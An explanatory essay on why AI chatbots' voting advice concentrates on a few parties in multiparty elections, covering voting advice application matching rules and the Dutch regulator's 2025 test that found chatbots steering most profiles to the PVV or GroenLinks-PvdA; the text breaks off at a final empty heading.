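# Why AI chatbots' voting advice concentrates on a few parties in multiparty elections

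## Asking a chatbot which party to vote for

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answer questions in ordinary language, and some voters now ask them which party to vote for. In a Dutch survey that de León, Votta and colleagues describe in a blog post for the University of Amsterdam, about one in ten respondents thought they were likely to do this. When many parties compete, the chatbots' recommendations tend to concentrate on a few of them, even when another party better fits the views the voter typed in.

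A hypothetical Dutch voter asks a chatbot for advice before the parliamentary election of October 2025. She wants shops to close on Sundays, opposes euthanasia, wants lower taxes for single-earner families, and would admit fewer asylum seekers. These are positions of the SGP, an orthodox Protestant party that has sat in the Dutch lower house since 1922 and has never held more than three seats. She lists her views and ends with: "Please advise me. Who should I vote for?" *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (Liberties, 2026) used the same request to test chatbots before a Hungarian election. The chatbot recommends the PVV, the anti-immigration party of Geert Wilders. The PVV shares her view on asylum, but it is a secular party, and her other views fit the SGP better.

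The voter is hypothetical, modelled on a test by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Its press release *AP warns* (2025) lists the SGP among the parties that chatbots almost never put first, even when the input exactly matched those parties' views.

### Why there are so many parties, and why some are nearly alike

In British House of Commons elections, each district elects one member, the candidate with the most votes. A party with a tenth of the vote in every district wins nothing, so its supporters have a reason to move to a bigger party. Political scientists call the resulting pull towards two large parties Duverger's law. Proportional systems remove much of that pressure because they fill several seats at once, roughly in line with vote shares.

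The number of seats sets the bar. In *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), Flanigan and Volić give the usual quota for one proportional system, in which voters rank candidates. If $n$ voters fill $k$ seats, a candidate needs

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n}{k+1} \right\rfloor + 1$$

votes to be sure of one. A group of like-minded voters large enough to fill the quota twice can elect about two candidates. With one seat the quota is a simple majority. With six seats, the number in each constituency of the Welsh parliament since 2026, it is about 14 percent. Most democracies let people vote for party lists instead of ranking candidates, and the exact formulas differ, but the logic carries over. The Netherlands treats the whole country as one district with 150 seats, so about 0.7 percent of the vote is enough to enter parliament. Germany and Hungary keep the number of parties down with a threshold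 of 5 percent.

A low electoral threshold lets parties survive, although it does not create them by itself. In *Fact check*, Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) count 27 parties on the 2025 Dutch ballot. The Dutch regulator's test included 15, according to Tech Policy Press.

It also lets a party survive alongside another with similar positions. Politicians who fall out with their leader can start a new party with most of the same programme, as the founders of the Dutch right-wing party JA21 did when they left Forum for Democracy in 2020. Researchers often picture parties and voters as points in a space, where each voter prefers the nearest party. One axis might run from left to right on the economy and another from libertarian to authoritarian on questions of personal freedom. Fifteen parties do not spread evenly over such a space. On the Dutch right, the PVV, JA21, Forum for Democracy,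 the SGP and the farmers' party BBB all want less immigration, but they differ on religion, farming, the European Union or style. If two parties agree on 27 of 30 issues, only the voter's answers on the other three can tell them apart. A rough idea of where the parties stand is then enough to match a voter to a group of similar parties, but not to choose among them.

Two days before Israel's October 2026 election, in which 38 lists competed, Kahan (קאהאן, 2026) gave four chatbots the same set of political views for *רגע לפני הקלפי*, an article on the news site ynet. The views combined a hard line on security with a regional settlement, a free market, separation of religion and state, a constitution and a broad coalition. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shortlisted the same three parties, but ChatGPT and Claude put Gadi Eisenkot's party first, while Gemini preferred the joint list of Naftali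 Bennett and Yair Lapid. Grok chose a fourth party, Yair Golan's Democrats. Since the views were the same each time, the differences must have come from the chatbots.

In a two-party election, the voter's side determines the party, and a random guess is right half the time. With fifteen parties, a random guess is right one time in fifteen, and knowing the voter's side may still leave six or seven parties to choose from. A chatbot can also recommend the wrong party on the correct side. If it sent every left-wing voter to one left-wing party and every right-wing voter to one right-wing party, it would look perfectly balanced between left and right. The extra parties do help researchers. A linguistics student who ran ChatGPT through a Dutch voting questionnaire in 2023 told Leiden University (2023) that a country with many parties lets you "measure many more nuances" than the United States with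 its two.

There is a further complication, which starts at three options: "the party that fits best" may not have a single answer. Flanigan and Volić's survey has an example with eleven voters and four candidates, and it works just as well for one voter with eleven issues and four parties. Suppose each issue ranks the parties by how close they are to the voter:

| Number of issues | Closest | Second | Third | Furthest |
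|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | B | D |
| 1 | A | C | D | B |
| 4 | C | A | B | D |
| 5 | B | D | A | C |

A wins every comparison between two parties. It is closer to the voter than B on six of the eleven issues, closer than D on six, and closer than C on seven. But if a party gets three points for each issue on which it ranks first, two for each second place and one for each third, B wins with 20 points to A's 19. Both methods are sensible, yet they recommend different parties. They would always agree if there were only two parties on the list.

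### How a chatbot arrives at a party

A chatbot runs on a large language model. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) describes such a model as generating text by predicting the most probable continuation of its input, using patterns from the vast body of text it was trained on. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, the program picks one of the likelier ones and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. At some point in the reply to "Who should I vote for?", the next piece has to begin a party's name. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same question can produce different names on different occasions.

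The probabilities come from training. The developer runs the model over web pages, books and news articles, has it predict each next word, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual word more likely. What the model can produce about the SGP comes largely from sentences that mention that party, which are far rarer than sentences about the PVV. Most chatbots also learn primarily from English-language sources, typically American ones, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), a news item on a Danish study of chatbots. A Dutch party that foreign newspapers write about therefore has an advantage over one that only Dutch newspapers cover.

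Developers then tune the model. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. Tuning affects the chatbot's tone and caution, and largely determines whether it will name a party. It may also affect which party the chatbot names, though Atkinson and Saproza consider that influence almost impossible to trace.

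Training text stops at a cutoff date, often many months before an election. Many chatbots can search the web for newer information. The program adds the pages it finds to the input, and the model responds to the question and the pages together. The answer can then include a party that published its manifesto last week, if the search finds a page the program can read.

None of these steps is a matching rule, a formula that ranks parties by comparing their positions with a voter's answers. Voting advice applications, the websites that many Europeans use to help them choose a party, apply such a rule and nearly always publish it. Simon points out in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that general-purpose AI systems disclose no clear method for political matching. A chatbot can print an issue-by-issue comparison, and Atkinson and Saproza find that language models tend to use policy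 preferences and priorities somewhat as a matching rule does. But the comparison is also generated text, so a reader cannot check whether the recommendation followed from it. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the Dutch regulator's project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that neither his agency nor the public nor journalists can work out exactly why a chatbot gives a particular answer.

A simplified calculation shows how this process could favour well-known parties. Write $v$ for the voter's views, and suppose that the model's odds between a famous party A and an obscure party B follow Bayes' rule:

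$$\frac{P(A \mid v)}{P(B \mid v)} = \frac{P(v \mid A)}{P(v \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The first ratio on the right measures fit, or how typical these views are of A compared with B. The second measures fame, or how much more often A's name comes up, whatever the views. If the views fit B twice as well but A comes up six times as often, the odds are ½ × 6, or three to one for A. A program that picked names in proportion to these odds would send three in four voters with these views to A, but one that always picks the most likely name sends all of them. B wins only if the views fit it more than six times as well as they fit A, which could happen if B holds views that hardly anyone else holds.

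Models do not carry out this calculation as a separate step, and a model that reasons through the issues before naming a party may depart from it considerably. Still, the calculation implies that little-known parties should lose the most recommendations when their programme closely resembles that of a well-known party. The SGP fits this poorly, because few Dutch parties have a more recognisable programme. Perhaps the religious items have little effect among the many others on which the SGP agrees with larger parties close to it.

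### The puzzle: which parties come out on top, and why

Fame in this sense is part of what researchers can call a party's salience, which is how readily a model brings up the party because of its size, media coverage, sharp profile or accessible web pages. (Political scientists also use "salience" for the importance a voter attaches to an issue, but "issue weight" is a clearer name for that.) Salience is a possible cause of concentration, which means that recommendations fall on fewer parties than the benchmark matches do. A benchmark match is the party that counts as the right answer for a given voter, either because a stated matching rule selects it or because a researcher built the voter's views from that party's programme. For example, a chatbot's advice is concentrated if fifteen test voters each match a different party and it recommends only four parties among them. Recommending a single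 party to all fifteen is correct if they all match that party.

A bloc is a group of parties on the same side of the political spectrum. A pole is the party that stands publicly for one end of it. The pole is not necessarily the most extreme party, since a smaller one may hold harder positions without being the party people associate with that side. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports the regulator's description of poles absorbing their blocs: one party on each side "hoovered up" the voters who leaned that way.

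Salience should be easiest to see in a chatbot's advice when the user has stated no policy views. The party the chatbot names in that case is its default recommendation. In a Welsh example from the BBC article *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, Summer posed as "Lauren", a fictional lorry driver, single and renting a flat, who worried about the cost of living and the health service. This comes close to stating no policy views, because almost any party would say that it shares those worries. ChatGPT suggested Labour or Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, and Grok suggested Reform UK, so defaults may differ between chatbots.

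The Dutch election of 2025 is not enough on its own to show whether chatbots favour the largest parties, the most extreme, the most written about, or the easiest to find online. The two parties that came up most in the regulator's test were the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. Both were large, as the PVV led the polls before the vote and The Jakarta Post (2025) reported that GroenLinks-PvdA and the Christian democratic CDA were narrowing the gap. The two favourites were also the poles of their blocs, and the press wrote about them constantly. Van der Burgt leans towards political position as the explanation, guessing that for a voter near one end of the spectrum, a party that clearly represents that end "seems like a safe choice" for a machine that works by statistics.

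Parties that have one of these properties without the others are more informative:

- The CDA was large but stood near the centre. If size drives the advice, chatbots should recommend it often, and if position at a pole does, they should pass it over.
- Denmark's Red–Green Alliance stands at the left end of its parliament and won only about 5 percent of the vote in 2022, so for this party the two predictions are reversed.
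- Hungary's Tisza rose from obscurity to become the main challenger to the government between 2024 and 2026. Polls showed a big party, while older training text contained almost nothing about it.

Asking the same chatbot the same question with search on and then off is a more direct test of the effect of availability on the web.

The concentration may also have a cause other than salience. Atkinson and Saproza raise the possibility that a model matches voters to parties reasonably but places the parties differently from the experts who supply the benchmark. If it places a centre-right party as softer on immigration than the experts do, it will send voters who want strict immigration policy further right, regardless of how well known the parties are. Or the model may favour the party that takes the strongest position on the voter's side over the one closest to the voter's own position, in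 which case a party at one of the poles would win on policy grounds alone. Researchers can test the first explanation by asking the model to place every party on the issues, without mentioning a voter, and comparing its placements with the experts'.

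## How voting advice applications match voters to parties

Researchers often use a voting advice application (VAA) to determine which party a chatbot should have named. The Dutch StemWijzer came out in 1989 as a booklet and on diskette and went online in 1998, according to StemWijzer's *Frequently asked questions*. People completed it more than 9.1 million times before the 2023 parliamentary election, according to *StemWijzer voor de Tweede Kamerverkiezing gelanceerd* (2025), an announcement by ProDemos, the foundation that makes it. People used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a service of the Federal Agency for Civic Education, 26 million times before the 2025 election, according to *Enhancing Voting Advice Applications* (van Veggel, Kamoen and Liebrecht, 2026).

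A computer compares a user's answers with the parties' positions mechanically, but people first have to decide which statements to use, what each party thinks of them and how to turn answers into numbers. They could reasonably make each of these decisions differently.

### Statements and party positions

StemWijzer's editors start several months before an election by reading manifestos, opinion polls and the news. For the European election, they drew up 60 to 70 statements and sent them to the parties, who answered "agree", "disagree" or "neither" and explained why. The editors then kept 30, favouring statements on which the parties clearly differed and trying to balance left-wing and right-wing topics.

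Wahl-O-Mat involves more people. According to HHU, the university in Düsseldorf, 10 to 25 young people draft about 100 statements at a weekend workshop, with help from political scientists, statisticians and journalists. They cut the list to around 80, and the parties respond to those statements. A statistical check then removes statements that don't distinguish well between the parties. The final version has 38 statements.

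This filtering helps when several parties are nearly alike. Two parties that agree on 27 of 30 issues in their manifestos may agree on far fewer of the selected statements, because the editors chose statements that divide parties. But the selection also leaves topics out. The hypothetical SGP voter cares about Sunday closing and euthanasia, and if neither is in the final 30, her StemWijzer result cannot reflect the views that set her apart from other right-wing voters. A different site might serve her better. Utrecht University's *Hulp bij de stemhulp*, a leaflet for Dutch voters, explains that the themes of different VAAs overlap only a little, which is one reason their advice differs.

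VAA makers also disagree about how to determine a party's positions. For StemWijzer, parties state their own positions, and staff check the answers against the manifestos and ask the party about any discrepancies. The developers of Kieskompas, another widely used Dutch VAA, derive party positions from manifestos and other public sources, and parties can point them to the right passage. For the German Wahl Navi, researchers reviewed politicians' public statements and contacted each party, according to Vox Pop Labs' *Methodenbericht Wahl Navi*. In Switzerland and Denmark, where voters can choose individual candidates, each candidate usually fills in the questionnaire.

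A party that answers for itself can take a position on matters its manifesto omits, but it can also shade its answers to attract users. It also needs enough staff to answer. In Belgium, the parties had 348 statements to answer for the 2024 Stemtest, across both language communities. Walgrave, Rihoux and Nuytemans (2024), in *De stellingselectie voor De Stemtest 2024*, acknowledge that the rush to answer so many statements was a serious obstacle in the previous edition.

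Working from documents avoids some of this, but manifestos can be vague. In the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's liberal FDP agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. When Dormuth, Franke and colleagues put the statement to Wahl.Chat, a chatbot that draws on party manifestos, it replied that the FDP was probably against it, since the party stressed innovative and climate-friendly heating (*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, 2025). A human coder who had only the manifesto, and not the FDP's own answer, might have hesitated as well.

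### Answers and issue weights

Users of StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat can agree, disagree or give a neutral answer. StemWijzer's makers defend the short scale by comparing it with a vote in parliament, where slight agreement makes no difference. Other VAAs offer degrees of agreement. On Smartvote, the main Swiss VAA, users answer an ordinary policy question with "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no", which the program stores as 100, 75, 25 and 0.

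A neutral answer normally counts as an opinion, while skipping a statement removes it from the calculation, but in practice users confuse the two. Van Veggel and colleagues describe a study by Kamoen and Holleman in which 60 voters thought aloud while they filled in a VAA. Many did not know what a term meant or what the current policy was, and few looked it up. These voters chose the neutral or "no opinion" answer disproportionately often, which makes the advice less valid.

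Most VAAs also let users say which statements matter most to them. StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat double the points for those statements. Smartvote gives important questions double weight and unimportant ones half weight. In the Kandidattest, the VAA of the Danish news outlet Altinget, a question counts double if the user marks it as important and triple if the candidate has marked it too.

### The matching rule

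StemWijzer uses the simplest matching rule, giving a party one point for each statement on which its answer is identical to the user's. Wahl-O-Mat also gives credit for close answers. It awards two points for the same answer, one if only the user or only the party is neutral, and none for opposite answers, according to bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022), the federal agency's own description of the calculation.

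The difference in scoring can change which party ranks first. Suppose a voter agrees with three statements. Party A agrees with one and rejects the other two, while party B is neutral on all three. Party A leads by 1 point to 0 under StemWijzer's rule, but party B leads by 3 points to 2 under Wahl-O-Mat's.

Wahl-O-Mat's rule is a version of the city-block distance, whose name comes from walking between two points in a city with a grid of streets. For each statement $i$, take the gap between the voter's answer $v_i$ and the party's answer $p_i$, multiply it by the issue weight $w_i$, and add up the results:

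$$d(v,p)=\sum_i w_i\,|v_i-p_i|$$

The party at the smallest distance ranks first. Many VAAs then turn the distance into a percentage. In an example from smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026), a voter answers "yes" to all four questions, while a candidate answers "no", "rather no", "rather yes" and "yes". The gaps between their answers are 100, 75, 25 and 0. They add up to 200, half of the possible 400, so the match is 50 percent.

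All these rules reward closeness or identical answers. Political scientists also use a directional rule, which starts from a different idea of what voters want. On this view an issue has two sides, and a voter likes the parties on her side more the more strongly they support it. The formula is a scalar product, with answers coded so that neutral is zero:

$$s(v,p)=\sum_i w_i\,v_i\,p_i$$

Here the party with the highest score is the best match. To see the difference, suppose answers range from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree") and all issue weights are 1. A voter who mildly agrees with two statements and mildly disagrees with a third answers (1, 1, −1).

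| Party | Answers | City-block distance | Scalar product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | (1, 0, −1) | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| Extreme | (2, 2, −2) | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |

The moderate party is closer to the voter, but the extreme party scores higher on direction. The moderate party's neutral answer is not the reason, because even a party with exactly the voter's own answers would score only 3 on direction, half as much as the extreme party. A chatbot that reasoned by direction would send voters with mild views to extreme parties.

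StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat have no "strongly agree" option. If the same voter and parties used them, the voter and the extreme party would both answer agree, agree, disagree. The extreme party would be a perfect match, and the moderate party would come second because of its neutral answer. With only three answer options, a rule that rewards closeness can therefore give the same advice as the directional rule.

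Pure directional matching is rare, but EUVox, a VAA for the 2014 European election, averaged the two approaches. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) gives its formula for a question with five answer options. The distance between a voter and a candidate, which can reach 200, is 0 if both "strongly agree" but 37.5 if both "agree".

### A list or a map

StemWijzer lists the parties in a column with the best match at the top, and users can open a table of all the statements to see where they agree with each party. If the leading parties are less than 5 percent apart, the user can start a "shootout" of three to five extra statements. Wahl-O-Mat also shows the percentages in a bar chart. Since 2020, its users have been able to change an answer or a weight afterwards and see how the ranking changes.

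Kieskompas is best known for its map, which shows the user as a point among the parties. One axis runs from left to right on the economy and the other from progressive to conservative. Unlike a ranked list, the map shows which parties are close to each other, but it reduces many answers to two numbers. Suppose two economic statements are each scored from −2 (most left-wing) to 2 (most right-wing). A voter who answers (2, −2) and a party that answers (−2, 2) disagree as much as possible on both statements, yet both average zero and so get the same position on the economic axis.

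The political scientist Simon Otjes objects in *Wat is het probleem?*, an article in Leiden's university newspaper *Mare*, that parties move across the map between elections simply because the mix of questions has changed. André Krouwel, who founded Kieskompas, concedes that Dutch voters' opinions need three, four or even five dimensions, but thinks users could not read such a chart. He says a single left–right line explains at most 60 percent of the positions, and he considers two dimensions the best compromise.

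### How far the design changes the advice

The matching rule strongly affects which party a voter is advised to choose. In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) recalculated the advice for real StemWijzer users by applying other spatial models to their answers, and found that most would have received different advice.

Berdoz and colleagues tried seven rules on the answers of nearly half a million Smartvote users from the 2023 Swiss election. One was the rule Smartvote used at the time, Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which squares the gaps before adding them up. The table shows how four of the rules divided the top recommendations among five parties. The last column gives the share of users whose first-ranked list came from the party they named as their favourite.

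| Matching rule | Social Democrats | Greens | Green Liberals | The Centre | Swiss People's Party | Favourite party ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 14.8% | 12.3% | 15.1% | 21.9% | 6.4% | 41.0% |
| City-block | 16.7% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 19.7% | 7.3% | 41.8% |
| Agreement count | 18.8% | 16.5% | 13.0% | 16.1% | 8.3% | 35.7% |
| EUVox hybrid | 19.7% | 18.3% | 11.4% | 15.8% | 8.2% | 40.2% |

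The Centre does best under the Euclidean rule, with 22 percent of the recommendations, although only 11 percent of users preferred it. Much of this is because the rule squares the gap between voter and candidate on each question, which makes one large disagreement count more than several small ones. Suppose half the voters answer "yes" (100) to a question and half answer "no" (0). A candidate who answers "yes" is 0 away from one half and 100 away from the other, so the average squared gap is 5,000. A candidate who answers "rather yes" (75) is 25 away from one half and 75 away from the other, so the average squared gap is 3,125. Without squaring, both candidates have an average gap of 50.

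Parties could exploit this. When Berdoz and colleagues softened every answer from one party's candidates, for example by changing "yes" to "rather yes", the party's share of recommendations rose by an average of 207 percent under the Euclidean rule and 46 percent under the city-block rule. Smartvote currently uses the city-block rule, according to its 2026 description.

The last column comes closest to testing which rule is right, but three of the four rules have nearly the same results. Using it as a test also requires assuming that voters already know which party suits them, and voters who know that have little need for a VAA.

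A matching rule also depends on the number assigned to each answer, which determines, for example, whether "agree" is closer to "strongly agree" or to "neutral". Most VAAs with graded answers space them evenly, but nobody has measured how far apart users feel the options to be. Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Distances*, tested the even-spacing assumption on Altinget's Kandidattest for the 2026 Danish election, which had 29 questions. They kept the distance from neutral to "agree" at 1 and varied the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree" ($\alpha$). Altinget keeps no user data, so they built artificial voters by drawing real candidates in proportion to their parties' votes and randomly changing some of their answers.

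Doubling $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 changed the top candidate for 37.7 percent of these voters and the top party for 21.9 percent. Halving it instead changed the top party for 16.6 percent. Small values of $\alpha$ helped candidates with strong views. Alternativet, a green party, gained up to 19.6 percent more matches, and the left-wing Red–Green Alliance also gained. Large values helped the Social Democrats.

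In the worked example above, the extreme party differs from the voter by one step of size $\alpha$ on each of three statements, so its distance is $3\alpha$. The moderate party's distance is 1 whatever the value of $\alpha$, so the extreme party is the closer match when $\alpha$ is below one third. At $\alpha = 0$, "agree" and "strongly agree" are the same answer, as they are on StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat.

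The choice of statements can have even larger effects, at least when someone deliberately abuses it. By picking the most favourable 12 of Smartvote's 75 questions, Berdoz and colleagues more than doubled the Greens' share of recommendations in the canton of St. Gallen. The largest gain they found for any party was 261 percent. Small, accidental differences in selection also matter. *It Takes So Little to Change So Much* (Astante, Sinatra and Sekara, 2026) examined another Danish Kandidattest, a 20-question test from the newspaper Politiken. Leaving out one question at random changed the recommended party for 21.6 percent of simulated users on average, and for 30.9 percent if the user had marked that question as important.

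That estimate is probably too high for real voters. The simulated users answered at random, so most of them had no coherent politics and were about equally far from many candidates. Someone who answers like a typical Social Democrat should have a clearer best match. Astante and colleagues, however, think the patterns in real answers could weaken or strengthen the effect.

They also count it as a change when a tie appears or disappears at the top. In one test they added 1 to every number in the table from which the Kandidattest calculates distances. This adds the same 20 points to every candidate's distance, so no candidate can overtake another. The recommended party or parties still changed for 9 percent of users, because the program rounds agreement to whole percentages, and the new figures created some ties and broke others. Raising a single number in the table by 1 changed the party for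 10 percent at most, so rounding may account for much of that effect. It is unlikely to explain all of the 21.6 percent. (Ties need some rule of their own, and Smartvote's was alphabetical, which favoured candidates with surnames early in the alphabet.)

An 83 percent match on Politiken's application means something quite different from an 83 percent match on Wahl-O-Mat. In Politiken's table, even an identical answer adds 6 points of distance if the user has left the question at normal importance. A user who leaves all 20 questions at normal sees at most 83 percent agreement, even with a candidate who gave exactly the same answers.

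### What a VAA can and cannot settle about a chatbot

A VAA's most dependable data for researchers is its record of party positions, especially where the parties supplied the answers themselves. Dormuth and colleagues asked chatbots where each party stood on Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements and compared the replies with the parties' own answers. This test doesn't involve a matching rule. It measures whether a chatbot can accurately report the parties' positions, but not whether it would use that information when advising a voter.

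It is harder to establish whether the chatbot named the right party for a particular voter. If two parties are a few points apart on StemWijzer, another reasonable rule might reverse them, so a chatbot that names the runner-up has not clearly made a mistake. It would be fairer to rank the parties under several rules and count an error only when the chatbot's choice does badly under all of them. Accepting any of the top few parties would also help. Changing one number in Politiken's table affected the rankings of the top 15 candidates much less than those of the top three, with correlations of almost 0.9 and roughly 0.6 respectively.

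A VAA also covers only part of what a voter may reasonably care about. Its makers assume issue voting, in which people choose a party by comparing its policies with their own preferences. According to the Utrecht leaflet, politics is also about trust, people and ideology, and what a party delivers depends on the coalition it joins. If a user tells a chatbot that she distrusts a party's leader, that is a good reason for its advice to differ from the VAA's ranking. Comparing a chatbot with a VAA is therefore fair only if the chatbot receives the same information, namely the user's answers to the statements and the issue weights.

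The choice of rule matters less when recommendations are added up across many voters. In the Swiss data, changing the rule changed how parties ranked, but the top two together received between 35 and 46 percent of recommendations under each of the seven rules. These figures count several candidates per user, so first choices alone may be more concentrated. Still, if a chatbot recommended one of the same two parties to most of a similarly varied group of voters, the choice of benchmark rule would be unlikely to explain it.

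Researchers can avoid most of the uncertainty about individual voters by copying a party's own answers into the voter profile. That party is then at distance zero from the voter. Under the agreement count and the city-block and Euclidean rules, it ranks first or ties with a party that gave identical answers, whatever the issue weights and the spacing of the answers. Only a directional rule could still rank another party first. Under such a rule, a voter with the moderate party's answers, (1, 0, −1), scores 2 with that party and 4 with the extreme one.

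## The Dutch regulator's test of four chatbots

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) published its test of chatbots as voting aids on 21 October 2025, eight days before the parliamentary election. The AP is best known for enforcing privacy law, but it ran the test in its role as coordinator of algorithm and AI supervision in the Netherlands. Press reports had described chatbots giving voters slanted, arbitrary and incorrect answers, according to the AP's periodic report *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). Euronews (2025) identified the four chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat. The French company Mistral makes Le Chat, and the other three are American.

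### From party positions to voter profiles

The AP used the statements in StemWijzer and Kieskompas to make voter profiles that matched the positions of particular parties. It gave the profiles to the chatbots, asked for the three best-fitting parties, and checked whether the advice agreed with the party behind each profile (the benchmark match). Because the two tools determine party positions differently, using both made the test less dependent on either method.

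News reports differ on the number of profiles. Euronews gives 200 for each party in parliament, which makes 3,000 for the 15 parties in the test. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in total, or 100 per party. Both figures could be right if the AP made 100 profiles per party from each VAA, but that is a guess.

The discrepancy matters less than it seems. Even 1,500 profiles put to four chatbots would produce 6,000 answers, and if those were independent, the margin of error on a result of 56 percent would be little more than one percentage point. They are not independent, because the profiles for each party resemble each other, so a chatbot that misjudges a party will get most of that party's profiles wrong. Extra profiles would not change the test's main limits, which are that it covered 15 parties, four chatbots and one election.

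The AP's 2026 summary leaves out other details that could matter more: the wording of the prompts, how often it ran each profile, whether the chatbots could search the web, and how it counted refusals. For the design, it refers readers to a separate 2025 report, *AI-chatbots als stemhulp*. The press release attributes chatbots' advice to training data and information from the internet, but this is a general description of how chatbots work and doesn't establish whether they could search the web during the test.

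### What the chatbots recommended

The chatbots put the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 percent of cases. Dutch News reports about 30 percent for the PVV and about 25 percent for GroenLinks-PvdA. One chatbot, which the AP's press release does not name, put one of the two parties first in more than 80 percent of cases.

The progressive liberal D66, the conservative liberal VVD, the Socialist Party (SP) and the Party for the Animals (PvdD) came first much less often. BBB, the CDA, the SGP and DENK, a small party founded by two former Labour MPs of Turkish descent, almost never did, even when a profile matched one of them exactly. An AFP story in The Jakarta Post, *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025), reports that parties such as the CDA are almost never even "mentioned". The press release supports only the weaker claim that they almost never came first. The chatbots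 named three parties each time, so a party could miss first place and still be listed.

The test used equal numbers of profiles for 15 parties, so a chatbot that always matched the benchmark would put each party first in one fifteenth of cases, or 6.7 percent. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA would together come first in 13.3 percent of cases, but their actual share was more than four times that.

At most 13.3 percent of the profiles could correctly lead to one of the two favourites, but 56 percent did, so at least 43 percent of the first recommendations were for a party other than the one the profile was based on. For the chatbot that recommended the two favourites more than 80 percent of the time, the minimum error rate is 67 percent. The true rates are probably higher, because this calculation counts every recommendation of another party as correct.

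One unusual chatbot could not have produced the result alone. If the four chatbots count equally and one had a share between 80 and 100 percent, the other three must have averaged about 41 to 49 percent, which is still at least three times the expected share.

Ignorance alone would not explain it either. A chatbot that knew nothing about Dutch politics and guessed at random would be wrong 14 times out of 15, but it would put the two parties first in only 13.3 percent of cases. The chatbots in the test strongly tended to recommend particular parties. The effective number of parties among their first recommendations was at most about six, compared with 15 if they had matched every profile correctly.

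The losses were also uneven. The two favourites gained 43 percentage points. If BBB, the CDA, the SGP and DENK received practically no first places, they lost almost 27 of those points. The other nine parties together lost about 16 and kept an average share of almost 5 percent each.

### The vacuum cleaner

The AP calls the pattern a *stofzuigereffect*, or vacuum cleaner effect. Chatbots assigned most left-wing progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing conservative profiles to the PVV. Each party had the same number of profiles in the test, so the PVV's 30 percent was four and a half times an equal share, and GroenLinks-PvdA's 25 percent was almost four times.

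This description is hard to reconcile with the AP's statement in its own press release that the chatbots arrive at the same two parties "regardless of the user's question or command". If that were literally true, a left-wing profile would be as likely to produce the PVV as a right-wing one. In the vacuum cleaner pattern, the chatbots use the voter's views to tell which side she is on, but fail at choosing among the parties on that side.

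The AP also concludes that the chatbots make the political landscape look more polarised and simplistic than it is, and that they almost never recommend parties in the political centre. Firstpost's *Don't let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* also cites Politico's account of chatbots pushing voters towards the extremes. The CDA fits this pattern well, but the other three parties that almost never came first fit it less well. The SGP and BBB are both on the right. DENK combines left-wing economic policies with more traditional views on some moral questions, so it belongs fully to neither of the two groups the AP describes. "Simplistic" therefore seems more accurate than "polarised", because the chatbots neglected parties that do not fit easily on a line from left to right as well as parties in the middle of it.

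### Size, polls and votes

Voters did not divide equally among 15 parties, so the recommendations are not directly comparable with the election result. The table shows the AP's findings beside the seats each party won before and after the test.

| Party | Share of test profiles | First recommendations | Seats in 2023 | Seats in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVV | 6.7% | about 30% | 37 | 26 |
| GroenLinks-PvdA | 6.7% | about 25% | 25 | 20 |
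| VVD | 6.7% | much less often | 24 | 22 |
| D66 | 6.7% | much less often | 9 | 26 |
| SP | 6.7% | much less often | 5 | 3 |
| PvdD | 6.7% | much less often | 3 | 3 |
| BBB | 6.7% | almost never | 7 | 4 |
| CDA | 6.7% | almost never | 5 | 18 |
| SGP | 6.7% | almost never | 3 | 3 |
| DENK | 6.7% | almost never | 3 | 3 |

The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA won 46 of the 150 seats (31 percent) in 2025 and 62 (41 percent) in 2023. Both shares are well below 56 percent, so a chatbot that ignored the profiles and named parties in proportion to their seats would have named these two less often. A chatbot that always named the largest party would have given more concentrated advice, because it would have named only the PVV.

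Party size could still explain why the chatbots almost never put the CDA first, even though it was polling level with GroenLinks-PvdA, which came first in a quarter of all cases. In mid-October the polls gave each of the two parties roughly two dozen seats and the PVV about 30. But the CDA had fallen to five seats in 2023, and a model trained mainly on text from 2023 and 2024 would have learned about it as a small party. The same goes for D66, which had nine seats and ended up as the largest party, narrowly ahead of the PVV in votes.

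The VVD is a better test case because it was large at both elections. In 2023 it won only one seat fewer than GroenLinks-PvdA. It had also supplied the prime minister, Mark Rutte, for almost fourteen years, so the models' training data must have included a lot of text about it. The chatbots still ranked it first much less often than GroenLinks-PvdA. A preference for parties at the poles explains this, since the VVD stands between the centre and the PVV. Party size does not explain it, and the quantity of coverage does not easily explain it. The foreign press's fascination with Wilders might explain why the PVV beat the VVD, but not why GroenLinks-PvdA did too.

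Size also doesn't easily explain the order among the smaller parties. BBB, with seven seats, did worse than the Party for the Animals, with three. The Party for the Animals may have benefited from having a sharper profile than most, but the SGP's profile is just as sharp and did not help it.

### What follows about causes

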